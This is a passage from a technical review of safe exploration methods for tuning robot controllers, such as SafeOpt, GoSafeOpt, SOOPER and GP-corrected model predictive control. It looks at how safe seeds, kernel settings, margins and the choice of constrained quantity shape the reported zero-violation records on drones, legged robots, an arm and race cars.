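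Thirty trials produced no violation. The first three were close to the seed, where the algorithm established a small safe region. It then tried settings farther away to expand that region, and finally concentrated on the best ones. The final controller responded quickly and smoothly, so the algorithm had not stayed safe merely by keeping to its initial settings.

Positive gains would have crashed the drone, but the nearest was eight length scales from the seed, so the algorithm excluded them by default, as it did the gain of 0.90 in the invented example. As the gains approached the unstable low values, the drone's scores probably worsened before it lost control. If so, a threshold just below the seed's score would have stopped the algorithm early, even with an invalid β.

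The printed settings don't quite fit this account. The prior standard deviation was 5 percent of the initial performance, and the noise standard deviation was 10 percent. If the threshold was 5 percent below the seed's performance, the seed's own pessimistic value would still be below the threshold after one trial. It would take about twenty identical results at the seed to raise that value above the threshold, yet the drone was exploring after three trials. At least one of these values must have been different in flight. This doesn't change the record of thirty safe trials, but readers can't work out from the paper how cautious the algorithm was.

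### Hand-tuned gains on a walking robot

Eight years later, Widmer and colleagues tuned a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. Its starting controller was already heavily engineered. One part planned the motion of the body and feet from a simplified physical model, and another converted the plan into joint torques using a more detailed model and the limits of ground friction. These torques alone didn't produce the desired motion on the hardware because the models left out joint friction and motor behaviour, so a final layer adjusted the torques to correct errors in joint angle and speed. GoSafeOpt tuned only the six gains of this layer.

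The team began with "roughly hand-tuned" gains, which were safe but performed poorly. The algorithm tuned the trot first and then the crawl, and the team reports that it found the best gains for both in only 50 learning steps. No violations occurred in three repetitions on the hardware. The tuned gains also greatly reduced the joint-angle errors.

A violation here meant that the combined joint-angle error exceeded a fixed limit at any moment. The appendix gives the length scales, 0.3 for the gains and 0.5 for the gait parameters, and the settings of the backup rule. It does not give the starting gains, the search ranges or the error limit, so the reader can't tell whether the starting gains were in the middle of a wide safe region or near its edge, or whether the search ranges included any dangerous gains. The quadrotor paper gives much more of this information.

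The appendix also sets β to 16. The paper's formula multiplies the standard deviation by β, which gives 16 standard deviations, far more than the 2 to 4 common elsewhere. Some papers instead use the square root of β as the multiplier, which would give 4, as in the 2022 successor of GoSafe. If the formula is correct as written, the algorithm was extremely cautious near its seed.

A seed that is safe for one task, floor and level of disturbance may not be safe for another. When the team pushed the robot or put socks on its feet to make them slip, it tended to fall with the starting gains but stayed upright with the tuned gains. The theorem for this algorithm also requires a known safe setting for every gait the user requests, so a safe trot controller is not automatically a valid seed for the crawl. Widmer and colleagues argue that an engineer can typically meet this requirement with a cautious,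 stable controller.

The starting controller can't explain the safety of every trial, either. The team alternated ten steps inside the safe set with five that could test settings outside it, relying on a backup controller if the robot neared a limit, so up to a third of the trials may have depended on the backup.

If the engineers found the starting gains by trial on the robot, the violation count leaves out any falls during that hand-tuning. The algorithm's clean record would then cover only the tuning that came afterward. A team with a new robot would also have to find safe starting gains, without help from the safety theorem.

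### Why the first trial needs prior knowledge

A better algorithm may not remove the need for a safe starting controller. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that staying safe without prior knowledge is a "generally ill-posed" problem, because nobody can certify a controller as safe without assuming something about the unknown system.

Before the quadrotor's first trial there are no data, so the team can choose the gains only from what it already knows. On an identical drone with the sign of the pitch command reversed, gains of (−0.4, −0.4) would push the drone away from its target, and positive gains would be the sensible choice. If the team can't rule out the reversed drone, it can't certify either choice. More generally, if for every controller there is some possible system on which it fails, no first trial can be certified safe, and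 one that goes well does so by luck.

The argument doesn't require a seed in SafeOpt's sense. A GP with a high prior mean can classify settings as safe before any trial, but then that mean is the prior knowledge. A robot arm could begin by holding still, but its engineers would have to know that holding still is safe, which it isn't for a drone in the air. Knowing one safe controller is also not enough for exploration, because without some assumption about how safety carries over to similar settings, the robot can only repeat that controller.

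Vignola and colleagues derive the starting controller from a model. The user supplies a prediction of the robot's behaviour, which can come from a simulator or recorded data, and a bound on the prediction's error. Their theorem assumes that at least one controller keeps the expected cost below the safety limit, by some margin, on every system within that error bound. A larger bound makes it more plausible that the real robot falls within it, but fewer controllers then meet the safety condition, and if the bound is too large, none do.

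The guarantee of good performance also depends on the starting set of controllers. It covers only controllers connected to that set by a continuous path of safe controllers. The path has to keep some distance from the safety limit, so the guarantee may not cover controllers that can be reached only through a narrow safe region.

Similar assumptions appear in other branches of control. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) requires the robot to start in a known safe set of states, such as positions and speeds, and compares this to SafeOpt's seed. It also draws a parallel with model predictive control, which replans the robot's motion at every step and typically requires each plan to end in a set of states where the robot is known to be able to stay safe.

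### Starting from a trained policy

Hand-tuning becomes impractical for a neural network controller, usually called a policy, with thousands of adjustable numbers. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, obtain a cautious starting policy from a simulator or recorded data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, then improves on that policy using the real robot.

In simulated tests, the researchers trained the starting policy on many variations of the simulated robot and added a penalty wherever the variations gave different predictions of what would happen next. This penalty steers the policy away from situations where a small modelling error could matter. When working from recordings, they learned a model of the robot and penalized actions whose outcomes the model could not predict well.

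SOOPER also uses the starting policy as a backup. Before each action, it adds the safety cost so far in the trial to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the starting policy took over after that action. If the total reaches the permitted budget, the starting policy takes control. The policy must therefore meet a stricter condition than SafeOpt's seed. The safety theorem assumes that, with high probability, the starting policy's expected future cost from every state is no higher than that of the best safe policy. A single successful run from the usual starting position can't establish this.

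The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled race car whose controller acted 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Wendl and colleagues trained the starting policy in a physics-based simulator and repeated the experiment five times. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice the starting policy's reward, and the measured cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. The cost depended on the car's kinetic energy when it touched an obstacle, so the car could touch one without exceeding the limit.

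In a second test, the team replaced the simulator-trained policy with one trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, about ten minutes, collected by running the simulator-trained policy. SOOPER again improved the policy and met the constraint in five repetitions. This shows that recordings can supply the starting policy, but they still have to be collected safely.

In simulation, SOOPER also reached good performance from three starting policies with different levels of caution. On a harder navigation task, two variants that kept a backup policy but learned their main policy from scratch failed to reach good performance within 200 trials. A good starting policy therefore saves learning time as well as making the first trial safe.

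Vignola and colleagues used the same car setup to test how much a good start helps by itself. They first collected 25,000 steps with a safe but mediocre policy and trained their models on them. They then did three runs of 75 trials each on the car, enforcing the cost limit separately in each of several learned models of the car. This kept the car within its safety budget, which allowed light contact with the tyres. A version that started from the same data but enforced the limit only on the models' average prediction incurred higher costs. Since both versions had the same starting data, the most likely explanation is that the first used its models more cautiously. The safety theorem can't explain the difference, because the models were neural networks and the team states that the guarantees it proved for GPs do not carry over to them.

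## Prior knowledge in kernels, simulators and physics models

To move beyond its safe seed, a robot needs prior knowledge about how far safety extends. Robotics papers use the word "prior" for several kinds of such knowledge, which play different roles in the safety theorem.

Kernel settings are the choice of kernel, the length scale, the prior standard deviation and the noise level. The theorem's assumptions depend on these settings, because a norm bound that holds for one length scale may fail for another. For example, if a robot scores +1 and −1 at two gains 0.125 apart, those scores imply a norm of at least 1.5 with a length scale of 0.05, but at least 5.3 with a length scale of 0.5.

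A prior mean is a guess at the function's value before any trial. It can come from a nominal physics model, an engineer's simplified equations for the robot, so that the GP only has to learn the model's error. The theorem doesn't assume that the guess is right. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the mean to zero without loss of generality, because the theorem still applies after subtracting a known mean from every score. The norm bound then has to hold for the difference between the true function and the model's prediction. A good model makes this difference small and smooth, so a smaller bound is enough, but a badly wrong model can make it more irregular than the original function.

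The basic theorem covers only noisy measurements of the real robot's function, so it doesn't cover data from a simulator or a similar machine, which measure a different function. If a team adds simulated trials to the GP as though they were real, the noise assumption fails wherever the simulator is consistently wrong. The team can instead use the data to choose kernel settings or a prior mean. The theorem allows any way of choosing these, as long as the norm bound holds for the result.

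### How kernel settings determine the first step

Suppose the safe seed has a noise-free score two prior standard deviations above the safety threshold, the prior mean is at the threshold, and the GP uses the Matérn kernel given earlier. Let ρ be the kernel's correlation between the seed and a candidate setting. In units of the prior standard deviation, the predicted mean at the candidate is 2ρ above the threshold and the predicted standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The candidate joins the safe set if

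$$2\rho\ge\beta\sqrt{1-\rho^2},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \rho\ge\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{4+\beta^2}}$$

With β = 2, the correlation must be at least 0.71, which holds up to about 0.62 length scales from the seed. With β = 3, it must be at least 0.83, which holds up to about 0.42 length scales. The last two columns of the table convert these distances into changes in a gain.

| Settings | First step, in length scales | Length scale 0.05 | Length scale 0.5 |
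|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.62 | 0.031 | 0.31 |
| β = 3 | 0.42 | 0.021 | 0.21 |
| β = 2, prior standard deviation doubled | 0.32 | 0.016 | 0.16 |

In the bottom row, the seed's score is unchanged but now lies only one prior standard deviation above the threshold. This has the same effect on the first step as doubling β to 4.

Close to the seed, the pessimistic value falls by about √3·βκ/ℓ per unit change in gain, where κ is the prior standard deviation and ℓ the length scale. The GP therefore acts much like an implicit limit on the function's slope. For the invented one-gain robot, this limit is about 17, which is why the GP's first safe set was narrower than the one LoSBO computed with an explicit limit of 10. Berkenkamp and colleagues also say that κ/ℓ determines how steep a function the prior allows.

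Most published multipliers are between 2 and 4, and going from 2 to 4 only halves the first step. The length scale has no customary range, and a tenfold error in it changes the step tenfold. The quadrotor, for example, started from gains of −0.4 and became unstable toward −0.6. With the idealized seed score above, β = 2 and a length scale of 0.05, the first safe set for a single gain would run from about −0.43 to −0.37 after one trial at the seed. With a length scale of 0.5, it would run from the bottom of the search box to −0.09, which includes gains near −0.6.

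### Settings chosen by judgement on the quadrotor

Berkenkamp and colleagues chose the kernel settings from their understanding of the quadrotor. For the linear controller, they set the length scale to 0.05 because they expected performance to be very different after a gain change of 0.05 to 0.1. They mention that even an inaccurate physics model could have improved the prior and sped up learning, but they had no model of the quadrotor's sealed on-board controller.

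In a later experiment, they tuned a nonlinear controller through two other parameters, a time constant and a damping ratio. They expected the linear controller's performance to be roughly quadratic in its gains and the nonlinear controller's to be less smooth. They kept the length scale at 0.05 to encourage caution and set the prior standard deviation to 20 percent of the initial tracking error, about the improvement they expected. They write that these settings "turned out to be conservative for the real system".

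That remark suggests that the short length scale partly made up for the caution lost by using an invalid β. The team had deliberately chosen cautious settings, but it learned how cautious they were only from the trials. This caution also required extra trials, and the paper notes that, in general, a less informative prior requires more evaluations on the real system.

A setup's caution depends on the prior standard deviation as well as the length scale. For the same experiment's limit on angular velocity, the length scale was 0.2, four times longer. But the prior standard deviation was 0.25 radians per second, and the drone could hardly stay more than 0.1 below the limit while performing the manoeuvre. If β was again 2, a noise-free seed value of 0.1 would certify a step of only about 0.024, so the large prior standard deviation more than cancels the longer length scale.

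### The GoSafeOpt robot arm

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) combined engineering judgement with a simulator. A Franka Emika Panda, a robot arm with seven joints, had to move its hand along a known path without hitting a nearby wall. An impedance controller pulled the hand toward its target like a damped spring. The algorithm tuned the spring's stiffness in each of the three spatial directions, and a fixed formula set the damping to match.

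Each gain was expressed as a multiple of the manufacturer's value, so setting all three to 1.0 reproduced the controller that came with the arm. The search covered values from 0 to 1.2 for each gain and started with all three at 0.6. The score rewarded accurate tracking, and the safety constraint was on the hand's distance from the wall.

The team ran GoSafeOpt three times, with 50 trials per run, and none of the 150 trials violated the constraint. During trials outside the safe set, the software checked 100 times a second whether a backup controller should take over, and the backup took over in at least one trial. In two of the three directions, the best gain was 1.2, the highest value the search allowed. The final controller was stiffer in those directions than the manufacturer's and tracked the path better.

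SafeOptSwarm, a SafeOpt variant for larger parameter spaces, ran for the same number of trials from the same seed, also without a violation. It has no backup controllers, so avoiding violations on this task doesn't require them, although GoSafeOpt's trials outside the safe set may still have depended on them. Both algorithms used the same search box, a β of 3 and a length scale of 0.1 for the gains. They also benefited from the manufacturer's earlier work, which had found stiffness values suited to the arm.

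The kernel settings made the algorithms cautious. The arm's GP used the squared exponential kernel, which assumes smoother functions than the Matérn kernel. If the prior mean was at the threshold, a first measurement two prior standard deviations above the threshold would let the algorithm certify a change of only about 0.05 in a single gain as safe, while the top of the search box was 0.6 from the seed. Sukhija and colleagues do not report how much of the box was dangerous, so it's unclear how much of this caution the arm needed.

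The GoSafeOpt researchers first used a simulator of the arm to find a range for the kernel settings, β and the distance rule that triggers the backup. They then fixed β and refined the other settings through "controlled safe experiments with the hardware". The simulator stage can't have removed all risk, since even in simulation GoSafeOpt violated safety constraints in about 0.1 percent of trials on one task, with β set to 4.

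### Whether the tuning phase counts as exploration

The count of 150 safe trials excludes the earlier tuning trials. Whether they should be included depends on what the team did in them. A team that only repeats the seed controller, for instance to measure the noise, takes no exploration risk because it tries nothing new. Sukhija and colleagues suggest such experiments to estimate how far the arm can move between two measurements, which their safety theorem also requires.

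A length scale is harder to refine this way, because repeating one setting gives no information about how quickly the score changes between settings. The team needs trials at two or more settings, and SafeOpt addresses the problem of choosing the second one safely. Such trials count as exploration under the definition of learning by trial on a real system.

Tuning trials also affect what later runs can show. Suppose a team starts with a length scale of 0.2, sees the hand come uncomfortably close to the wall, stops the run, and changes the value to 0.1. Later runs may be safe because of what the team saw in the stopped run. Sukhija and colleagues neither count nor describe their tuning trials, so nothing suggests that this happened. But their three runs used settings already adapted to the arm, so they can't show how the first settings would have performed.

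Tuning the kernel in advance need not invalidate the theorem, because the theorem treats the arm's function as fixed. A team can choose a kernel from earlier data, discard those data and start a run under the guarantee, as long as the norm bound holds for that kernel. But trials near the seed can't establish that the bound holds near the wall, and Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions are hard to verify in practice.

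It can be reasonable to leave tuning trials out of the count when the same settings are reused for many tasks or many copies of a machine, because the risk of tuning is then spread over all later use, as with calibrating an instrument. A team with a single new robot does not get this benefit, so it needs to know how many hardware trials the whole process took, including those used to set the kernel, and how many of them went wrong.

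### Data from slower flights and other machines

Learning from an easier task on the same robot can avoid new tuning trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues first had the quadrotor learn to fly a circle of one metre radius at one metre per second. They then added speed to the GP as an input with a length scale of 0.25 metres per second, so that two results are strongly related only if both the controller parameters and the speeds are similar. The team always chose the highest speed for which the model already certified some parameters as safe, and so reached 1.8 metres per second.

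If the kernel for speed was also of the Matérn type, the correlation between results is at most 0.48 for speeds 0.25 metres per second apart, and about 0.03 between 1.0 and 1.8 metres per second. In that case, the first flights gave almost no direct evidence about the last ones, and the drone had to gather evidence at the speeds in between.

The theorem covers this use of earlier data, but its norm bound must then hold for parameters and speeds together, and at least one safe setting must be known at every speed the algorithm visits. If none is known at some speed, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest stopping and asking an expert for help.

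*Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues, 2023) aimed to replace the engineer's judgement with data collected beforehand. Meta-learning here means learning the prior from existing data sets, so that the GP starts a new task with suitable assumptions. The method builds on F-PACOH, a meta-learning algorithm designed to give reliable uncertainty estimates when data are scarce. The method uses the data to measure how good a prior's uncertainty estimates are, and searches for priors that meet the safety requirement. On benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system, the learned priors made safe Bayesian optimization converge faster while maintaining safety.

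Fitting the prior to earlier data sets makes its choice less dependent on intuition, and a team can check the prior before the new machine moves. The method works only to the extent that the new machine resembles the sources of the data. If the earlier data come entirely from controllers that performed well, they contain little information about how abruptly performance collapses beyond the stability limit, and a prior can fit them well yet be overconfident there. As with hand-tuned starting gains, the new machine's violation count leaves out any failures during this earlier work.

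### A race car with a physics model and a GP correction

Besides supplying a prior mean for a score, a physics model can predict where the robot will be. Model predictive control uses these predictions, and a GP can correct them. *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression* (Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger, 2017) tested this on a miniature remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a track as fast as possible without touching the boundaries.

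The nominal model treated the car as a bicycle, with one front and one rear wheel, and used a simplified formula for the tyre forces. The GP learned the errors in the model's predictions of forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. The team assumed on physical grounds that these errors don't depend on where the car is on the track, which made the GP's task easier. Every 20 milliseconds, the controller planned 30 steps (0.6 seconds) ahead and carried out only the first step.

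The car first drove 20 laps with the nominal model alone. The model was good enough to drive the car and collect data, but it was not well tuned, so the car drove somewhat erratically and broke its constraint in a number of small collisions with the boundaries. Hewing and colleagues don't report how many collisions there were or what share of the time the car stayed within its limits.

The team then trained the GP on 325 data points from these laps and drove another 20. Almost all the systematic and persistent problems disappeared. The average lap time fell from 10.32 to 9.61 seconds, and the average prediction error fell by more than half.

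The improvement had several possible causes. The GP made the predictions more accurate, but the new controller also kept a margin from the boundary that the nominal controller lacked. It reduced the permitted distance from the centre line, *r*, to

$$\tilde r=r-\sqrt{\chi^2\,\lambda_{\max}}$$

where λ_max is the largest variance of the predicted position in any direction and χ² sets the desired probability. In addition, the nominal controller finished its calculation within the required 20 milliseconds only 76.3 percent of the time, compared with 99.8 percent for the new one. Hewing and colleagues credit both the better model and the caution, but did not test them separately.

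Hewing and colleagues kept the margin small by setting χ² to 1. A normally distributed position error in two dimensions falls within the corresponding region with a probability of only 39 percent. A car whose predicted position is exactly at the reduced limit could have up to about a 16 percent chance of crossing the nearby boundary at that step. The controller also dropped the margin for the last 10 of the 30 planned steps. This was workable because the car replanned 50 times a second and could correct most errors before they mattered. Hewing and colleagues explicitly accept losing strict guarantees in exchange for fast computation.

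The car hit the boundaries while collecting its training data, so the experiment isn't safe exploration in SafeOpt's sense. A small model car can withstand that, but a machine that can't would need a nominal controller that is already safe enough for collecting data.

A simulated underwater vehicle in the same paper shows the effect of caution more clearly. The GP started with no data about the friction that the linear nominal model left out, so it could do little to correct the model when the vehicle first changed pitch. But because its predictions were uncertain, the controller planned to stay some distance from the pitch limit. A controller that used only the linear model exceeded that limit during both pitch changes in the test.

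### Later models with a learned correction

Later racing work suggests that accurate predictions can do much to keep a car within the track limits, even without a statistical margin. *L4acados* (2024) describes software for predictive control with learned models and reports running it on a miniature race car and a full-scale test vehicle. In a simulated comparison, a controller with the exact vehicle model drove close to the track limit but stayed within its safety margins. The car broke the limit with the nominal model but respected it in every case with GP corrections.

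A more accurate model doesn't necessarily keep a car further from its limits, because a team can also use the added accuracy to drive faster. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) uses a GP to learn the difference between a simple racing model and a high-fidelity vehicle model, and its stated aim is more aggressive driving.

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a GP to learn which states are safe, rather than to correct a physics model, and demonstrates the method on a physical robot arm that handles unknown objects. The theory assumes a norm bound, a safe set of starting states, and known probabilities for where each action leads. These probabilities take the place of a physics model, and an engineer has to justify them for objects the robot has never touched.

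Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, do use a GP to correct a physics model, but only in simulation, and name hardware tests as a next step. They start from a linear model, *Ax* + *Bu*, where *x* is the system's state and *u* the control input. For this model they design a stabilizing controller and a function *V*, similar to an energy, that decreases as the system approaches its target. The method then looks for an input that satisfies

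$$\nabla V(x)^{\mathsf T}\big(Ax+Bu+\mu(x)\big)+\beta\,\sigma(x)\,\lVert\nabla V(x)\rVert+\lambda V(x)\le 0$$

Here μ is the GP's correction, σ is its uncertainty and λ is the required rate of decrease. If the GP's intervals are valid, *V* decreases even in the worst case they allow. Unlike the SafeOpt theorem, this one explicitly assumes a nominal physics model and a controller that stabilizes it.

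The choice of kernel strongly affected whether the intervals were valid. Tonini and colleagues trained GPs with different kernels on the same data and counted how many test values fell inside intervals that should contain 95 percent of them. They tested a simple system with two state variables and a process with three connected water tanks.

| Kernel | Two-variable system | Second water tank |
|---|---|---|
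| Squared exponential | 34.0% | 54.3% |
| Matérn 3/2 | 27.0% | 99.9% |
| Matérn 5/2 | 74.5% | 93.6% |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 100.0% | 81.5% |

The polynomial kernel did best on the two-variable system because the missing part of that model was quadratic. An engineer would have to know this in advance to choose that kernel. The Matérn 3/2 kernel, which Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the quadrotor, had the worst coverage on the two-variable system and the best on the second tank.

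Poor intervals did not lead to violations, however. Tonini and colleagues ran twelve rounds of exploration on the two-variable system without a violation, even though the nominal 95 percent intervals contained only 37 percent of the test values in the first three rounds. From the fourth round on, they contained all of them. The method itself used a β of about 2.5, which made its intervals about 30 percent wider than those tested, but the extra width is unlikely to have made up for such low coverage.

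The safety condition may have made up for the poor intervals, since it guards against the worst case at every step and Tonini and colleagues describe it as conservative. The nominal controller can't be the whole explanation, because without the safety condition it drove the two-variable system out of its permitted range and, in the water-tank simulation, let one level fall to 44.8 percent, just below the 45 percent minimum.

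## Which quantity is constrained, and with what margin

The kernel settings and safe seeds described above protect a measured quantity, such as a tracking score or the distance to a wall. Engineers choose that quantity because they expect it to reach its threshold before anything breaks. The safety theorem does not guarantee that this expectation is correct, so a robot can satisfy its constraint and still be damaged.

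### What the guarantee covers

Berkenkamp and colleagues' theorem guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every trial satisfies every constraint the team has written down. Let η be the probability that some trial in the run satisfies all of them and still damages something. Then

$$P(\text{no damage})\ge 1-\delta-\eta$$

The user chooses δ, but η depends on the robot, the room and the choice of measurement, and no theorem gives its value. If η is 0.2, lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 only raises the bound from 0.75 to 0.79.

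The guarantee also applies to each setting's average result, but the robot has to survive every trial. On the quadrotor, overhead cameras measured position accurately, and Berkenkamp and colleagues included noise in the model of the tracking score mainly to allow for differences in the drone's starting position, which change the flight itself. If a setting's average score is exactly at the threshold and the noise is symmetric, half of its trials fall below the threshold without contradicting the theorem. In their 2026 review, Stenger and colleagues apply the safety requirement to the noisy result of each trial, which is closer to what happens to the robot.

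### The quadrotor crash

In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned a nonlinear controller on the same drone they had used for the linear one. From the position error *e* (target minus actual position) and its rate of change *ė*, the controller computes a desired acceleration

$$a_{\text{des}}=\frac{e}{\tau^2}+\frac{2\zeta\,\dot e}{\tau}$$

and converts it into a tilt angle. The time constant τ sets how quickly the drone should correct an error, and the damping ratio ζ how strongly it resists overshooting. The safe seed was τ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.8. The drone again had to move one metre within a five-second trial, but the score was now based only on the root-mean-square tracking error, which is the square root of the average squared distance from the target position.

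In one version of the experiment, this score was also the only safety constraint, with the threshold at 75 percent of the seed's performance. Aggressive settings tend to score well because they reach the target sooner. The algorithm's safe set grew to include time constants as low as 0.3, and the team aborted the run after the first serious crash.

Under this formula, reducing τ from 0.9 to 0.3 makes the response to a position error nine times as strong. At the start of the one-metre move, the seed controller, with τ = 0.9, commands an acceleration of 1.2 metres per second squared, which needs a tilt of about 7 degrees if the drone keeps its height. With τ = 0.3, the controller commands 11 metres per second squared, which needs a tilt of almost 49 degrees. It also amplifies measurement errors nine times as much, and Berkenkamp and colleagues write that this amplified noise can lead to crashes.

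They explain that the new score did not represent safety in the way the linear controller's score had. The new score depended only on position, whereas the earlier one combined position error with velocity, roll angle, angular velocity and the size of the commands, so violent flying lowered it.

Berkenkamp and colleagues don't report the tracking error of the crashed trial. If the drone hit the ground early, its error was probably large enough to violate the stated constraint, which would mean the GP's prediction was wrong. If it crashed near the end of the five seconds, the trial may have satisfied the constraint, in which case even a valid guarantee would have allowed it.

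To remedy this, the team added a second constraint, which limited the drone's highest angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second (about 29 degrees per second). They chose angular velocity because fast rotation indicates that a drone is oscillating around its target. Besides the length scale of 0.2 and the prior standard deviation of 0.25 given earlier, they set the noise standard deviation for this constraint by hand, to 0.1. They considered this value relatively small and justified it by noting that the constraint depends on a single measurement of angular velocity.

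With this limit, exploration stopped before any violation. The algorithm tried larger damping ratios instead of continuing to reduce the time constant. These ratios allowed slightly smaller time constants while keeping the rotation moderate.

This is strong evidence that the choice of constraint matters, because the task, controller and general method stayed the same. Angular velocity may not have been the best quantity to constrain, though. A setting must pass every constraint to enter the safe set, so another strict constraint might also have kept the drone away from the aggressive settings. If the team learned from the crash what to measure, the later run was safe partly because of that crash.

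### How a margin protects the robot

The margin is the distance between the threshold the algorithm enforces and the point at which physical harm begins. Suppose harm begins a distance *m* below the threshold. At the edge of the safe set, the GP's mean is β standard deviations above the threshold. The true value must therefore be

$$\beta+\frac{m}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations below the mean before anything breaks, where σ is the GP's standard deviation at that setting. With β = 2, σ = 0.1 and a margin of 0.2, this comes to 4, so the margin protects the robot as much as doubling β would. With σ = 0.5, it comes to only 2.4. A fixed margin therefore helps most near settings the robot has already tried, where σ is small.

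The threshold is the obvious place to build in a margin. Rotating at the quadrotor's limit of 0.5 radians per second does no damage in itself, so the limit probably left some margin before a crash. Berkenkamp and colleagues don't report the angular velocity at which the drone loses control, so the size of this margin is unknown. The limit also left the algorithm little room to explore, since it is hard to fly the one-metre move while staying below 0.4 radians per second.

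A large noise setting has a similar effect. Suppose the seed reached 0.4 radians per second, 0.1 below the limit, and β was again 2. After one trial, the GP's pessimistic value for the seed would be about 0.1 above the limit, and it would fall below the limit only after five identical trials. The seed stays in the safe set regardless, but its neighbours can join only if their pessimistic values are below the limit. If the sensor was more accurate than the noise setting implied, the algorithm was in effect enforcing a stricter limit than 0.5, especially in early trials.

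When Sukhija and colleagues tuned a robot arm with GoSafeOpt in 2023, they set the noise of the wall-distance constraint to 0.3 prior standard deviations, six times the value for the tracking score. With their β of 3, a setting tried once passes the test only if its measured result is at least 0.94 prior standard deviations above the threshold. With the tracking score's noise value, 0.15 would have been enough. Overstating the noise adds caution without violating the theorem's noise assumption, because noise that stays within a small limit also stays within a larger one. Readers can easily overlook this source of caution in a table of settings.

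The length of a trial also affects the margin. Suppose a controller makes the drone oscillate with a peak angular velocity that starts at 0.1 radians per second and doubles every five seconds. A five-second trial ends at 0.2, well within the limit of 0.5, but the drone would pass that limit after about 12 seconds. A short trial can therefore end before the drone crashes, and the controller can be accepted as safe even though it would fail in longer use.

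### Would a violation have caused damage?

In the 2016 circle flight, the drone had to follow a point moving at one metre per second. Berkenkamp and colleagues limited the root-mean-square tracking error to 0.2 metres and the angular velocity around the two horizontal axes to 0.5 radians per second. The starting controller's time constant was too large, so the drone lagged behind the point and flew a smaller circle. The tuned controller followed the circle much more closely, and every trial stayed within both limits.

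Breaking the tracking limit would usually have been harmless. A drone flying exactly the right circle but 0.2 seconds late is already at the limit, and the delay does no damage unless there is an obstacle nearby. When the team later raised the speed, they had to stop at 1.8 metres per second to stay within this limit. The drone could perhaps have flown faster without crashing, but it would not have followed the point with acceptable accuracy.

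The limit also applied to an average. If the trial again lasted five seconds, the drone could have been 0.6 metres off for half a second and still passed, provided it was accurate the rest of the time. Near a wall, that could matter far more than a small constant lag. The angular-velocity limit, by contrast, applied to the worst moment. The same limit of 0.5 left more room than in the one-metre move, because the drone always pointed toward the centre of the circle, which should ideally keep its rotation around those axes at zero.

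For the arm, violating the constraint could have caused real damage. Sukhija and colleagues drew a rectangle around the wall and required the hand to stay some distance outside it. A slight violation would only have brought the hand into this buffer, but a larger one could have caused a collision. They don't give the buffer's width, so we know from the 150 trials without a violation that the hand never entered the buffer, but not how close it came to the wall.

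The rare violations mentioned earlier, in one of their simulated tasks, were much less serious. The constraint was evidently meant to keep the hand from getting more than 8 percent farther from its target than it was at the start, although the printed formula has the opposite sign. The hand can break that limit without colliding with anything or even moving fast.

On the quadruped, the constraint limited the sum of the squared errors of the twelve joint angles. A leg swinging freely could exceed the limit without damage. The constraint didn't include the body's height or tilt, so the robot could fall over while its joints followed their commands accurately. Widmer and colleagues left joint speeds out of the hardware constraint because the measurements were too noisy, and instead penalized them in the score. This steered the algorithm away from settings with strong motor vibration, but a trial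 with strong vibration would not have counted as a violation. Their zero violations therefore mean that joint-angle errors stayed within an unstated limit. The claim that the robot had no unsafe interactions depends on how well that limit represents danger.

### What zero violations means with a loose or strict threshold

The invented one-gain robot shows how the threshold affects a violation count. Suppose damage begins at a score of 0 and the worst gain in the search box scores −1. If the team sets the threshold at −3, no trial can violate it. Even random search would report zero violations, including when it broke the robot. The GP's pessimistic value for an untested gain is about −2, which is above the threshold, so the algorithm would classify the whole search box as safe after the first trial.

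If the team sets the threshold at 1.0 instead, a trial that scores 0.8 counts as a violation even though it is far from causing damage. The first safe set shrinks from 0.31–0.49 to 0.38–0.42. Zero violations would then be good evidence that the robot avoided damage, because every damaging trial would also be a violation. It would be weaker evidence that the GP's intervals were valid, because the narrow safe set would keep the robot close to its seed. With a threshold of 1.4, the algorithm would have no violations because it would never leave the seed, even if it repeated the trial many times and scored 1.5 each time.

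A constraint in a real experiment can rule out harmless controllers while allowing dangerous ones. In the quadrotor's tracking-only run, a controller much slower than the starting controller would have violated the constraint without endangering the drone, while aggressive controllers counted as safe until one of them crashed. Raising the threshold would have excluded more of the slow controllers but still allowed aggressive ones that tracked well, so the team needed to measure something else.

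A violation count is easier to interpret if the team also reports how much of the search box breaks the constraint and how much is physically dangerous. Measuring either on the robot would require unsafe trials, but a simulator can give a rough estimate.

### Who chooses the limit

A team that can tolerate some failures can learn the limit from them. In *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020), Marco, Baumann and colleagues tuned four gains of Solo, a light four-legged robot, to make it jump as high as possible. High jumps need large motor currents, but too much current makes the voltage drop, which shuts down all the motors and makes the robot crash on landing. The constrained quantity was the sum of the eight motors' peak currents, and nobody knew the limit in advance. The GP used the measured current from each successful jump, but for a failed jump it used only the fact that the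 current had been above the limit.

In 50 trials, the robot had ten failures in a region of high gains, many of them interspersed with its best jumps. The algorithm estimated the limit at 112.34 amperes. The highest jump reached 0.78 metres, compared with 0.65 after manual tuning, and used about 104.5 amperes. A cautious limit of 100 amperes would have ruled out that harmless jump. Marco and colleagues point out that a limit set too high would instead classify failing controllers as successful.

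Their method needs failures to locate the limit, so it is unsuitable for a robot that must never fail. Even where failures are acceptable, the estimate needs a margin to serve as a safety threshold. In tests on artificial functions with a known limit, the estimates were slightly too permissive on average, because the method assumes that the limit is somewhat above the worst successful result.

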